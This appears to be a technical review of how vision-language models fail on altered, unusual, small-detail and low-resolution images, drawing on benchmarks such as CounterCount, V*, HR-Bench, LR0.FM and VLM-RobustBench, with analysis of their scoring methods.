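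Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these figures use the majority answer of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes. When the models were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. They gave the usual number for roughly two thirds of the pictures with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added. This makes sense, since an extra tail is visible, while a missing leg might be hidden behind another.

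The models did far better here than on the VLMBias animals. The multiple-choice format probably helps, and some of the changes are much larger, such as a giraffe with five heads. Many of the models are also newer, including Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026. It had the highest score on ordinary pictures (96.9%) but got only 47.5% on altered ones. Two open models, Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 27B (62.1%), scored highest on altered pictures, ahead of both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

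These scores are for models with reasoning mode turned off, so they may understate what the models can do. In four open models that the researchers tested both ways, turning reasoning on raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points. No results on any of the tests in this section have turned up for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models of late 2026. The failure persisted into mid-2026, but it is unknown whether these models share it.

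Larger models are not reliably better or worse. In VLMBias, the larger versions of two open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, gave the usual answer more often than the smaller ones. In *CounterCount*, accuracy on altered pictures rose with size in most open model families but fell in Gemma 3.

### Strange scenes and overlooked objects

Counting tests cover only one kind of surprise, while ContraSense, a benchmark that Lin, Su and colleagues published in November 2026, covers five: objects in the wrong place, with the wrong attributes, at the wrong size, in physically impossible situations, or in a state that contradicts their function. Examples include a boat in a bathroom and a burning ice cube. GPT-4.1 wrote captions for such scenes, and the image generator FLUX.1-dev drew them. Five people then checked 18,000 candidates and removed those where the picture didn't match the caption or the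 question gave away the answer. This left 4,698 questions, six for each picture.

The main score is strict. It gives credit for a picture only if the model answers all six questions correctly:

score = (1/N) Σ minⱼ pᵢⱼ

where N is the number of pictures and pᵢⱼ is 1 if the model answers question j about picture i correctly and 0 otherwise. Here are the results for four of the eight models, next to their scores on a set of ordinary scenes:

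| Model | Ordinary scenes | Strange scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86.1% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 92.0% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 81.0% | 35.9% |

People scored 96.0% on the strange scenes. The strict scoring makes the gaps look larger than they would if each question were scored separately. If a model's errors were independent, answering 92% of individual questions correctly would give a score of about 60%, so GPT-4.1 may be answering most questions about these pictures correctly.

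The comparison with ordinary scenes is also looser than in *CounterCount*. The ordinary pictures were made separately rather than by editing the strange ones, and some of their questions differ. The ordinary set is easier because it contains the common-sense questions that models could answer from visual noise. The differences between types of strangeness are more informative. GPT-4.1 scored 62.3% on objects in the wrong place but only 45.5% on objects in a state that contradicts their function. All eight models are from 2025 or earlier.

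*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from much the same group, uses real photographs and looks for objects from familiar categories that don't fit the scene or have an unusual form. The objects in these everyday and street photographs had already been labelled by people. Two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each label fits its picture, and a model flagged an object if the score was very low or if another category scored higher. Objects flagged by only one model went into a "simple" set, and objects flagged by both went into a "hard" set. After sampling, the two sets contained about 40,000 yes-or-no items.

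The researchers asked ten models whether each picture contained the object, and also whether it did not, so that always saying "yes" would score 50%. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Ordinary | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini (version not given) | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
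| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |

Every model did much worse on the flagged objects, though Qwen2.5-VL did better on the hard set than on the simple one. Asking for step-by-step analysis raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary objects to 78.1%. Counting was poor everywhere. GPT-4o counted the objects correctly in 48.3% of ordinary cases and 36.0% of hard ones, so an unusual setting explains only a small part of its counting errors.

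It is less clear why the flagged objects are hard. A cup might get a low score because it is lying in the road, or because it is tiny and half hidden behind a wheel. OODBench doesn't separate these cases, and it doesn't show the same cup in an ordinary setting. It is good evidence that models overlook objects that don't stand out, but weak evidence that they do so because expectations override what is in the picture. There is even less evidence on unusual viewpoints, because *CounterCount* deliberately keeps the viewpoint fixed and the viewpoint category in OODConceptBench covers only matching models.

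### Not seen, or seen and overruled?

The fact that most wrong answers match the usual number doesn't settle this question, since either failure would produce that pattern.

The strongest claim that models detect the change comes from Vo, Dang and colleagues, who trained a probe on the vectors of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. The probe was right 95.3% of the time on the vision encoder's output and 89.1% on the language model's last layer. The full model scored 49.7%, no better than chance, and answered "4" for nearly all the five-legged animals. The researchers conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects.

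The five-legged pictures were edited, so if the four-legged ones are unedited originals, as in the main test, the probe may have learned to detect traces of editing instead of the number of legs. Some of the model's trouble with legs may also be trouble with counting, since it was only 65.5% correct at telling four plain rectangles from five, even though nobody has strong expectations about how many rectangles there should be.

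Giving the models hints produced more ambiguous evidence. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini an example of a normal animal and one of a five-legged animal, then told them the next one had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, but three quarters of the test animals were five-legged mammals, so a model could have done well by copying "5" from the example. With the hints, o4-mini gave the usual number in only 13% of cases, down from 97%, yet its accuracy was just 8.3%. Most of its answers were neither the usual number nor the right one, which suggests that it had not seen the legs clearly enough to count them.

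Alzahrani and colleagues argue that models have the evidence but underuse it. Two small open models paid more attention to the counted parts when they answered correctly than when they answered wrongly. When the researchers artificially increased that attention in 14 open models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 3.3 points, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each model. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did warning the models that some pictures had been altered. These gains support the argument, but each is small next to a gap of 42 points.

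Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, added crops and enlarged views of the changed part to altered pictures. These helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had little effect on several open models or made them worse. The prompts reminded the models of the usual case, which made the test harder than a neutral question would have.

Training can also test whether the information was available. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes an experiment in which two small Qwen2.5-VL models were trained on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals with varying numbers of legs. Their scores on the VLMBias animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%. Their accuracy on an unbiased set of animal-counting questions stayed high, so they had not just learned to give unusual numbers. The drawings probably taught them little about what legs look like in realistic pictures,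 which suggests that they could already detect some of the extra legs but had not used that information in their answers. The training helped much less with other kinds of object.

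## Image size, visual tokens and small details

In a picture of a five-legged puma, the extra leg covers a good part of the image, so a model that misses it had plenty of pixels to work with. A sign in the background of a street photograph may cover only a few thousand pixels out of twelve million. Many models shrink a photograph that large before processing it, which leaves even fewer pixels for the sign.

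### From pixels to visual tokens

A model that cuts a picture into square patches, each p pixels on a side, ends up with

patches = (height / p) × (width / p)

after rounding each quotient up to a whole number. If the model then merges blocks of m × m patches, the number of visual tokens is the number of patches divided by m². For example, a 448 × 448 picture with 14-pixel patches gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, and merging them in blocks of 2 × 2 leaves 256 tokens. Each token then covers 28 × 28 pixels.

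Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of tokens. The computation needed for attention can grow sixteenfold, because attention relates every token to every other. Developers therefore limit the tokens per image by resizing every image to a fixed square, cutting it into a limited number of tiles, or keeping its native size up to a maximum.

The oldest method, which LLaVA uses, is to resize every image to a fixed square. If a photograph of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels contains a sign 80 pixels wide and 40 tall, fitting the photograph into a 448-pixel square divides every length by about 9. The sign is then about 9 pixels wide, which is less than the width of one 14-pixel patch. The number of pixels that cover the relevant detail after resizing is called its effective resolution. Here it is about 40, down from 3,200 pixels in the original photograph. A sign that filled a third of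 the width of a 448-pixel picture would have a far higher effective resolution, even though the picture is much smaller.

*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes how models in the InternVL family divide a picture into tiles. The model picks a grid with the picture's proportions and at most twelve cells, resizes the picture to fill the grid, and cuts it into tiles of 448 × 448 pixels. Each tile produces 256 tokens. The model also gets a small overview of the whole picture, since no single tile shows how the parts fit together. The street photograph would fill a grid of 4 × 3 tiles, or 1,792 × 1,344 pixels, and the sign would be 36 pixels wide, though a tile boundary might still run through it.

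The grid depends mostly on the picture's proportions and hardly on its size. When Zhao and colleagues raised the target size from 224 to 2,048 pixels, the number of tiles stayed the same for 70.2% of questions. A 400 × 300 copy of the street photograph would also get twelve tiles and use as many tokens as the original, even though enlarging it adds no detail.

With native-size processing, the number of tokens grows with the size of the picture, up to a limit. Alibaba's Qwen models work this way and used from about 37 to 15,000 tokens per picture in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. If a picture exceeds the limit, the model usually shrinks it.

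The limits of commercial models vary widely. OpenAI uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels. Its GPT-6 Astra has a "high" setting that allows 2,500 patches and an "original" setting, the default, that keeps nearly all pictures at full size but rejects any with more than 30,000 patches. Anthropic's *Vision* gives a patch size of 28 × 28 pixels for the company's Claude models. From version 4.7 on, they allow 4,784 tokens and a long edge of 2,576 pixels, while older ones stop at 1,568 for both. For the street photograph, the rules work out roughly as follows:

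| Processing | Size after resizing | Patches or tokens | Width of the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 448-pixel square | 448 × 336, plus padding | 256 | 9 pixels |
| Claude, older models | 1,269 × 952 | 1,564 | 25 pixels |
| InternVL, 12 tiles and overview | 1,792 × 1,344 | 3,328 | 36 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 1,830 × 1,370 | just under 2,500 | 37 pixels |
| Claude, version 4.7 and later | 2,210 × 1,660 | about 4,700 | 44 pixels |
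| GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 4,000 × 3,000 | 11,750 | 80 pixels |

If the sign has a six-letter word on it, each letter is about 13 pixels wide at full size, 6 at the "high" setting and 1.5 in the fixed square. For Gemini 4, Google's *Media resolution* lists only token counts, 1,120 by default and 2,240 at most, which isn't enough to work out the sign's size in pixels.

With the "original" setting, GPT-5.6 rejects some large images. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 × 6,000 picture, which needs 35,344 patches. The "high" setting accepts the picture but shrinks it to 1,600 × 1,600, which keeps about 7% of its pixels.

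*Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the three methods in older models by shrinking 1,200 pictures to twelve sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the longer edge. Qwen2.5-VL, which uses native size, rose from 36.2% correct at the smallest size to 59.9% at the largest. InternVL2.5, which uses tiles, started higher, at 40.3%, but reached only 55.6%. The fixed-size model mPLUG-Owl3 rose from 33.3% to 40.4%. We would expect this pattern if native-size models get too few tokens from small pictures and make better use of large ones. But the models also differ in training, so the size method may explain only part of the pattern.

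### V*, HR-Bench and VisualProbe

Most questions about pictures don't depend on tiny details, so general benchmarks barely test this weakness. Wu and Xie (2023) introduced V* to test it directly, with 191 questions about crowded photographs that average 2,246 × 1,582 pixels. Some questions are about a property of a small object, such as its colour, and others are about where one object is relative to another.

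HR-Bench uses larger pictures. Its 8K version has 200 questions, half about single objects and half about relations between objects (*Toward Counterfactual Learning for Selective Re-Examination in Agentic Visual Search*, 2026). The 4K pictures are cropped from the 8K ones around the objects in question (*Revisiting Multimodal KV Cache Compression*, 2025). The objects therefore have the same number of pixels in both versions, but the 8K pictures show more of the surroundings, and the model may have to shrink the whole picture further.

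Researchers usually ask each HR-Bench question four times, with the answer options in a different order each time. Some papers report only the average over all 800 attempts. Others, including *Visual Parallel Search* (2026), also report a stricter score that counts a question as correct only if all four attempts are right. Scores from different papers are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

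VisualProbe asks about small targets among distractors, and *LogT* (2026) notes that it comes in easy, medium and hard levels. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RP-OPSD*, report scores on all three tests for two small open models, which they measured before training them on reduced pictures. The scores for the older Qwen2.5-VL are from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HART*:

| Model | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | VisualProbe |
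|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 78.5% | 70.1% | 61.0% | not reported |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 84.3% | 84.4% | 80.1% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.8% | 84.8% | 81.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, width and height halved | 69.6% | 79.3% | not reported | 34.8% |

The last two rows compare the same model on the same questions, but one uses a quarter of the pixels. With fewer pixels, accuracy falls by 15.2 points on V*, or 29 of the 191 questions. It falls by only 5.5 points on HR-Bench 4K, so most of the details in that benchmark must still be large enough to see when the image's width and height are halved. VisualProbe is hard even at full size, probably because the model has to find the right object among similar ones as well as see it clearly.

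Small differences in V* scores mean very little. For example, the two Qwen3.5 models' scores differ by one question. We found no results on these three tests for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so we don't know how much trouble the strongest models of late 2026 still have with small details.

### Paying for more tokens

All the remedies for lost detail work by giving the model more of the pixels already in the file. If the camera recorded the sign only 9 pixels wide, none of these remedies will make it legible.

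The simplest remedy is to raise the token limit. Zhao and colleagues measured what this buys, using 26 InternVL and Qwen models on four tests that include V* and HR-Bench. They fitted the share of wrong answers to

error = e + A / N^α + B / R^β

where N is the size of the language model and R is the number of visual tokens. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data, and e is the error that would remain however large N and R became. For the Qwen models, the median β was 0.17. Ten times as many tokens would then reduce the last term by about a third. If too few tokens accounted for 20 points of error at 500 tokens, for example, they would still account for between 13 and 14 points at 5,000. The researchers couldn't estimate β reliably for most InternVL models, because tiling kept the number of tokens nearly constant.

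The fitted error also hides large differences between questions. Zhao and colleagues followed each question through all the sizes of each model series. In 49.4% of cases, average accuracy was between 20% and 90%, and these cases gained most from scale. In another 30.7%, it was below 20%. This last group could include questions that a model gets right only at its largest settings, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in describing it as questions that stay wrong at every scale they tested. Still, the probability of the correct option in this group rose by only 0.014 on average between the quarter of settings that used the least compute and the quarter that used the most. Guessing among four options would get 25% right, so some of these questions may have a tempting wrong option or a wrong label, which more tokens would not fix.

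Reading text and identifying objects improved most reliably with scale, which makes sense because both depend on seeing details clearly. For reasoning about aerial and satellite scenes, the estimated minimum error was 78%.

More tokens also cost more. According to Anthropic's figures, a thousand pictures of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels cost about $5.18 with Claude Opus 5.5, and a thousand 4K pictures cost $19.14.

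### Cropping and zooming

Processing only the relevant part of an image at higher resolution often takes less compute than processing the whole image that way. If a model with a 448-pixel input crops a 400-pixel-wide piece of the street photograph that contains the sign, the crop fits without shrinking and the sign keeps all of its 80 pixels. The model only has to process one extra small image.

Wu and Xie built an early system of this kind, SEAL, from a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model. SEAL first checks whether the ordinary view is enough to answer the question. If not, it lists the objects needed for the answer, and a search model tries to locate each one directly. If its confidence is too low, the search model maps where the object is likely to be and searches the promising regions more closely. SEAL then adds a crop of each object and its coordinates to the input and answers the question.

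To teach the first step, Wu and Xie made 100,000 training examples about objects that were missing from the picture or smaller than 20 × 20 pixels. The correct response said that the question couldn't be answered and listed the missing objects. A failed search is riskier, because SEAL then adds a note that the object does not exist in the picture. If the search missed an object that is there, the answering step starts from a false statement.

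The model has to decide where to zoom from an overview in which the target may be nearly invisible. It can use context, for example by looking for a sign on a wall rather than in the sky, but this works less well for things in unexpected places. Another option is to divide the picture into tiles and inspect them all. In *Visual Parallel Search*, a second model examines the tiles in parallel, and the main model can then zoom in on what the second model finds. This avoids relying on the overview but requires processing every tile. *VisLens* (2026) points out that all such methods trade extra processing for better localisation, so it compares them on speed as well as accuracy.

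### Rewarding the right region

Reinforcement learning can teach a model where to zoom. The model attempts a question several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The usual reward depends only on the final answer, so a model that crops the wrong region but answers correctly from the whole image still gets the full reward.

Yang and colleagues checked how often this happens on 4,042 questions for which people had marked the relevant region. Qwen2.5-VL 7B answered 2,895 correctly, but in 36.5% of those cases it had picked the wrong region. For InternVL3 8B the figure was 63.8%. A region counted as right if it covered more than 30% of the marked area. This rule doesn't penalise oversized regions, so a box around the entire picture would pass.

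Their method, HART, hides the full picture during training so the model can't use it to answer after choosing a wrong region. The model sees a shrunken version and names a region, which HART crops from the original image. The model then has to answer from the crop alone. Before training, this procedure had already lowered the share of right answers with a wrong region to 21.5% for Qwen2.5-VL and 55.9% for InternVL3.

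HART also gives successful attempts more weight. The standard method, called GRPO, scores attempt i by its advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

where rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all attempts at the question. HART multiplies the advantage by 1 + k(rᵢ − mean), with k set to 0.6. If one of four attempts is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempt has an advantage of 1.73, which HART raises to 2.51, while each wrong attempt goes from −0.58 to −0.49. A second stage of training then shows the model the full picture again, because hiding it lowers accuracy.

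The first stage improved localisation. On TreeBench, Qwen2.5-VL found the right region in 50.2% of cases before training, 51.0% after ordinary GRPO and 75.4% after the first stage. The two stages together raised its accuracy on HR-Bench 8K from 61.0% to 71.9%, but the gains on HR-Bench 4K and V* were only 1.0 and 2.1 points. These results fit the expectation that zooming helps most where the model would otherwise have to shrink the picture most.

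Yang and colleagues report their largest gain with HART on MME-RealWorld-Lite, where accuracy rose 20.1 points, from 42.3% to 62.4%. Most of this gain reflects the training data, which came from the same benchmark. GRPO followed by the same kind of second stage reached 58.1%, so HART itself accounts for about 4 points.

### Choosing a size for each question

Many questions about a picture need very little detail. Few pixels are enough to tell whether a photograph of a city was taken by day or night, but reading the name on a distant building may require all of them. *Resolution as a First-Class Decision* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a router, a small network that takes the question and a 384-pixel copy of the picture and predicts how far the picture can be shrunk. The answering model then receives the resized picture and needs no changes.

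To train the router, the researchers built Res-500k, a set of 500,000 picture-question pairs from 12 kinds of task. Qwen3-VL 8B answered each question with the picture at ten sizes, from 10% to 100% of the original area. GPT-5.1 then compared the answers and labeled each pair with the smallest size that gave the same final result as the full-size picture.

An easier way to make labels would be to measure prediction loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the words of the full-size answer. Xia and colleagues reject this for two reasons:

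- The loss can be low when the picture is useless. Asked for the colour of the sky, a model can predict "blue" from a blur, so the method would label the blur as sufficient.
- The loss can be high when the picture is good enough. If the full-size caption is "A happy dog runs" and the model now prefers "A cheerful canine jogs", the expected words become less probable even though the meaning is the same.

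Comparing final answers solves the second problem but leaves much of the first. If Qwen3-VL guesses "blue" from the blurred image and also answers "blue" at full size, GPT-5.1 will judge the answers equivalent, and the blurred image will again count as sufficient. GPT-5.1 receives only the question and the answers, so it can't check whether the blurred image supports the guess. It is also instructed to treat the full-size answer as correct, so any mistakes Qwen3-VL makes at full size carry over into the labels.

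On 12 benchmarks, the router cut the computation of Qwen3-VL 8B by 40.9% and the time before the model starts to answer from 1.04 to 0.48 seconds. Average accuracy fell from 73.4% to 72.8%, with larger drops of 3.4 points on MMMU, a test of college-level problems, and 1.9 points on a Chinese-language test with many large pictures. The router saved much less on the InternVL3.5 models, removing only 9.7% of the tokens, because the tile grid often stays the same when the picture shrinks.

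Xia and colleagues argue that the router needs the question as well as the image, because accuracy rose from 65.9% to 70.0% when they added the question text. The claim is plausible, but the version with text also kept about three times as many tokens, which could explain much of the improvement.

The router also applies one size to the whole picture. The researchers acknowledge that a question about a distant licence plate in a 4K street scene forces it to keep even the sky and the road at high resolution, so it saves almost nothing.

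## Pictures that are themselves low in resolution

A distant face in security footage may cover only 16 × 16 pixels in the file itself, so a model has only 256 pixels to work with, no matter how far it zooms in.

### Shrinking a picture and enlarging it again

Researchers rarely have both high- and low-resolution photographs of the same scene, so they make the low-resolution version from the high-resolution one. In *LR0.FM* (2025), Pathak, Marjit and colleagues shrink pictures to as little as 16 × 16 pixels using bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the old ones around it. They then enlarge the result to the size the model expects, often 224 × 224. Enlarging adds no detail, but it keeps the number of patches the same. If a 16 × 16 picture is enlarged to 224 × 224 for a model with 14-pixel patches, each patch covers the area of one pixel from the small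 picture.

Without the enlargement, a model that keeps pictures at their native size would get fewer tokens as well as less detail. Qwen2.5-VL turns a square picture 1,344 pixels wide into 2,304 visual tokens and one 112 pixels wide into 16, so lower accuracy on the smaller picture could come from either the lost detail or the reduced number of tokens.

Like low resolution, blur removes fine detail, because it mixes each pixel with its neighbours. Noise adds random errors to the pixel values, which partly cancel out over a larger area. JPEG compression discards mostly fine patterns within small blocks but keeps the picture at its original size, so a moderately compressed photograph of a street sign usually stays legible. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that vision-language models cope fairly well with many common corruptions, presumably because web pictures often contain them.

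### Naming things from 256 pixels

LR0.FM covers 66 trained models from 10 families, most of them matching models such as CLIP, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP. Their task is zero-shot classification on 15 datasets, with categories that include everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, textures and types of land seen from a satellite. One mid-sized EVA-CLIP model had these average scores:

| Size before enlarging | Pixels | Accuracy |
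|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 69.6% |
| 128 × 128 | 16,384 | 68.8% |
| 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 65.2% |
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 53.5% |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 28.1% |

Removing 92% of the pixels lowered this model's score by less than 5 points. The other families' scores fell in a similar pattern, first at 64 × 64 and then much more steeply below 32 × 32.

To compare models, researchers often use relative robustness, the share of its full-size accuracy that a model keeps:

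γ = accuracy on small pictures / accuracy on full-size pictures

The simplest summary is the average of γ over all datasets. Pathak and colleagues found two problems with it. A model that never knew the answers has nothing to lose, so it can look robust. One version of a model called ALBEF named 2.7% of aircraft correctly at full size and 1% at 16 × 16, which is what guessing would give. Its γ is 37%, among the highest for that dataset. They therefore multiply γ by a factor that is close to zero for models near chance:

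Γ = γ × (1 − e^(−200E²))

where E is the full-size accuracy minus the accuracy expected from guessing. For ALBEF, E is 0.017 and the factor is about 0.06, so its score falls from 37% to about 2%. For a model 20 points above chance, the factor is almost exactly 1.

The other problem is that most of the datasets rank the models in much the same order, and together they outvote the rest. The ranking by average robustness had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking on ImageNet but only 0.26 with the ranking on EuroSAT, the satellite dataset. Weighted Aggregated Robustness, or WAR, gives each dataset d its own weight:

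WAR = Σ w_d Γ_d / Σ w_d

A search program found weights between 0.1 and 1 that made the overall ranking match the rankings on four selected datasets as closely as possible. The correlation with EuroSAT rose to 0.49, while the average correlation over all datasets fell from 0.89 to 0.87.

WAR is better suited to ranking these 66 models than to measuring how much accuracy any one of them loses, as Pathak and colleagues acknowledge. The correction for guessing is also incomplete. EuroSAT has ten categories, so a model whose accuracy drops from 50% to 10% is doing no better than chance. Its γ is still 20%, and the correction factor doesn't change that score because the model was far above chance at full size. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies before dividing would give a score of zero.

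Larger models generally kept more of their accuracy at low resolution, while more training data helped less reliably. Models trained on DataComp-1B usually did better than models trained on LAION-2B, which has over 500 million more pairs, and SigLIP did relatively poorly despite being trained on ten billion pairs. Pathak and colleagues attribute this to data quality, although the model families also differ in other ways.

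Although higher input resolution helps with small details in large photographs, models that take 336 × 336 pixels were generally less robust here than their 224-pixel counterparts. The 336-pixel models probably did worse because they stretch the same 256 pixels further, so each patch contains even less variation than in the pictures they trained on.

Many of the wrong answers were reasonable. The models confused vultures with bald eagles and bubbles with balloons, which suggests that they still picked up the overall shape and colour. These are selected examples, and the researchers do not report how many errors were of this kind.

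They also compared the internal vectors of an EVA-CLIP model at different resolutions, layer by layer. Vectors from the early layers differed most from those for full-size pictures. This makes sense if early layers respond to fine edges and textures, which the small pictures lack. Even so, at 16 × 16, the final vectors for different dishes in a food dataset overlapped so much that the dishes no longer formed distinct groups. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding for other corruptions, which shrink the differences between CLIP's vectors both within and between categories.

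### Steady losses and unstable answers

Models that answer questions about pictures do more than name a category, and some of their tasks need much less detail than others. Res-Bench compared ways of resizing at twelve picture sizes. Li and colleagues took its questions from 13 older benchmarks and discarded any that both GPT-4o and a large InternVL model could answer without the picture. The final 1,200 questions fall into six groups of 200. The researchers did not enlarge the shrunken pictures again, so some models also got fewer tokens.

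Picture size hardly affected accuracy on questions about the overall scene. A straight line fitted to all the models' results rises by only 2 points from the smallest size to the largest. For reading text, the line rises by about 46 points, from 30% to 76%, but the actual scores rose less evenly. They were very poor until the letters became clear enough, and larger pictures helped little after that. Accuracy on mathematics, logic and fine detail rose weakly with size and fluctuated more.

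A model can lose accuracy steadily as pictures shrink, or its answers can change erratically from one size to the next. Li and colleagues measure the changes with Absolute Continuous Error, or ACE, which adds up the differences between neighbouring sizes and ignores their direction:

ACE = Σ |accuracy at size i+1 − accuracy at size i|

Dividing ACE by average accuracy gives a relative version, and a rank correlation shows whether larger pictures tend to give higher scores.

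ACE mixes the two kinds of change. A model that climbs from 40% to 60% without a setback has an ACE of 20 points. So does a model that starts and ends at 50% but swings up and down by 20 points in total. Subtracting the overall rise from ACE leaves only the part due to setbacks, which comes to twice the sum of all the downward steps:

| Model | 112 pixels | 1,344 pixels | ACE | ACE minus the rise |
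|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 56.7% | 15.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.0% | 59.5% | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 36.3% | 58.5% | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.0% | 53.8% | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.2% | 59.9% | 29.9 | 6.2 |

For these models from 2024 and 2025, the main effect is a steady loss of accuracy as pictures shrink. Li and colleagues instead describe a widespread lack of robustness, with performance fluctuating unpredictably, and single out Qwen2.5-VL as the least stable model. It has the highest ACE, but about four fifths of that comes from the rise in its accuracy from a low starting point. Across eleven changes of size, its drops in accuracy total 3.1 points, or about 37 of the 1,200 questions.

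Averages can still hide unstable answers, since gains and losses on individual questions cancel out. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tracked each question through a wide range of distortions. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level problems, the mildest distortions turned 2.2% of all answers from right to wrong and 1.7% from wrong to right. The average therefore fell by only half a point, although nearly 4% of the answers had switched between right and wrong.

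### Distortions that look mild

VLM-RobustBench includes 42 kinds of distortion at three strengths each, plus seven that are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down. That makes 133 settings. The main comparison covers nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. On MMBench, a general test from which the researchers took 869 questions, two of the families lost the following numbers of points on average:

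| Distortion | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong JPEG compression | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Shrinking to 15% of width and height | 4.9 | 9.7 |
| Strong pixelation | 6.1 | 13.0 |
| Mild glass blur | 7.0 | 9.8 |
| Strong glass blur | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Strong elastic distortion | 25.3 | 26.3 |
| Sixfold enlargement | 28.7 | 30.6 |

Glass blur imitates a view through textured glass by shuffling nearby pixels. At its mildest setting, it lowered the nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average, far more than strong compression, which looks worse to most people. Saxena and colleagues conclude that how damaged a picture looks is a poor guide to how much a model's score will drop. They suggest that shuffling and warping do more harm because they move edges, so the contents of a patch no longer resemble anything in the training data, whereas compression and changes in brightness leave edges in place.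 They did not test this explanation, and it doesn't account for heavy noise, which leaves edges in place but lowered InternVL3.5's score by about 12 points.

Part of the mismatch comes from the severity scale. "Mild" isn't defined the same way across the 42 distortions, so mild glass blur may be a bigger change than mild fog. The three glass blur settings differ only in the amount of smoothing, and the loss shrinks as the smoothing increases. Perhaps the extra smoothing hides the jagged edges left by the shuffled pixels, which would make the "strong" setting easier for a model than the "mild" one.

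The researchers also counted how often the loss failed to grow consistently from mild to strong, which happened in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. These counts include any reversal, even one of a single question, and many of the losses are under a point. MMMU-Pro has only 532 questions in this test, so its figure probably includes many reversals that would disappear with a different sample.

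The largest loss, 33.9 points for Molmo2 8B, came from enlarging pictures to six times their width and height. This is surprising because enlargement removes nothing. Gemma 3 resizes every picture to a fixed square anyway, so it should receive almost the original, yet it lost 32.1 points. A likely explanation is that the procedure crops the enlarged picture to its original size, which would leave only the middle 3% or so. The paper gives the enlargement factor but doesn't say whether the pictures were cropped. Until someone checks, the 33.9-point loss is weak evidence that models are sensitive to resampling. The loss of 23 to 29 points from strong elastic distortion, which bends the picture, doesn't have this problem.

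The size of a loss also depends on how much the pictures help in answering the questions. The models scored 46.7 points higher with the pictures than without them on MMBench, but only 11.9 points higher on MMMU-Pro, so even completely unreadable pictures could not lower the MMMU-Pro score by much more than that. Saxena and colleagues therefore also divide each loss by the number of points the model gains from having the pictures. By this measure, strong zoom blur, which smears the picture outward from its centre, removes 78% of what the pictures contribute on MMMU-Pro but only 25% on MMBench.

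The version of *VLM-RobustBench* for the 2026 ICML conference extends the test to 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same overall pattern.

### Hidden pictures that appear after shrinking

Fewer pixels can also help. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) introduced HC-Bench, a set of 112 artificial pictures in which an ordinary scene contains a hidden word or object. For example, the bright and dark areas of a city street may form the words "New York". People can find the hidden content by stepping back or squinting. The researchers used an image generator to draw each scene around a pattern, and adjusted the pattern's strength so that people could see it but it did not look unnatural.

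Eleven models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and LLaVA-1.5, almost never found the content hidden in full-size pictures. Most scored 0%, and the highest score was 5.4%. Telling them to zoom out or adjust the contrast made no real difference. When the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, the scores rose to between 91% and 100%. The abstract gives the result as over 99%, but only some models scored that high, and the average is about 98%.

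The pictures contain different information at two scales. The small details show windows, trees and people, while the hidden letters exist only in the broad pattern of light and dark. Shrinking a picture helps in this case because it averages away the details that obscured the letters and keeps the broad pattern, so the letters become the most prominent thing in the picture.

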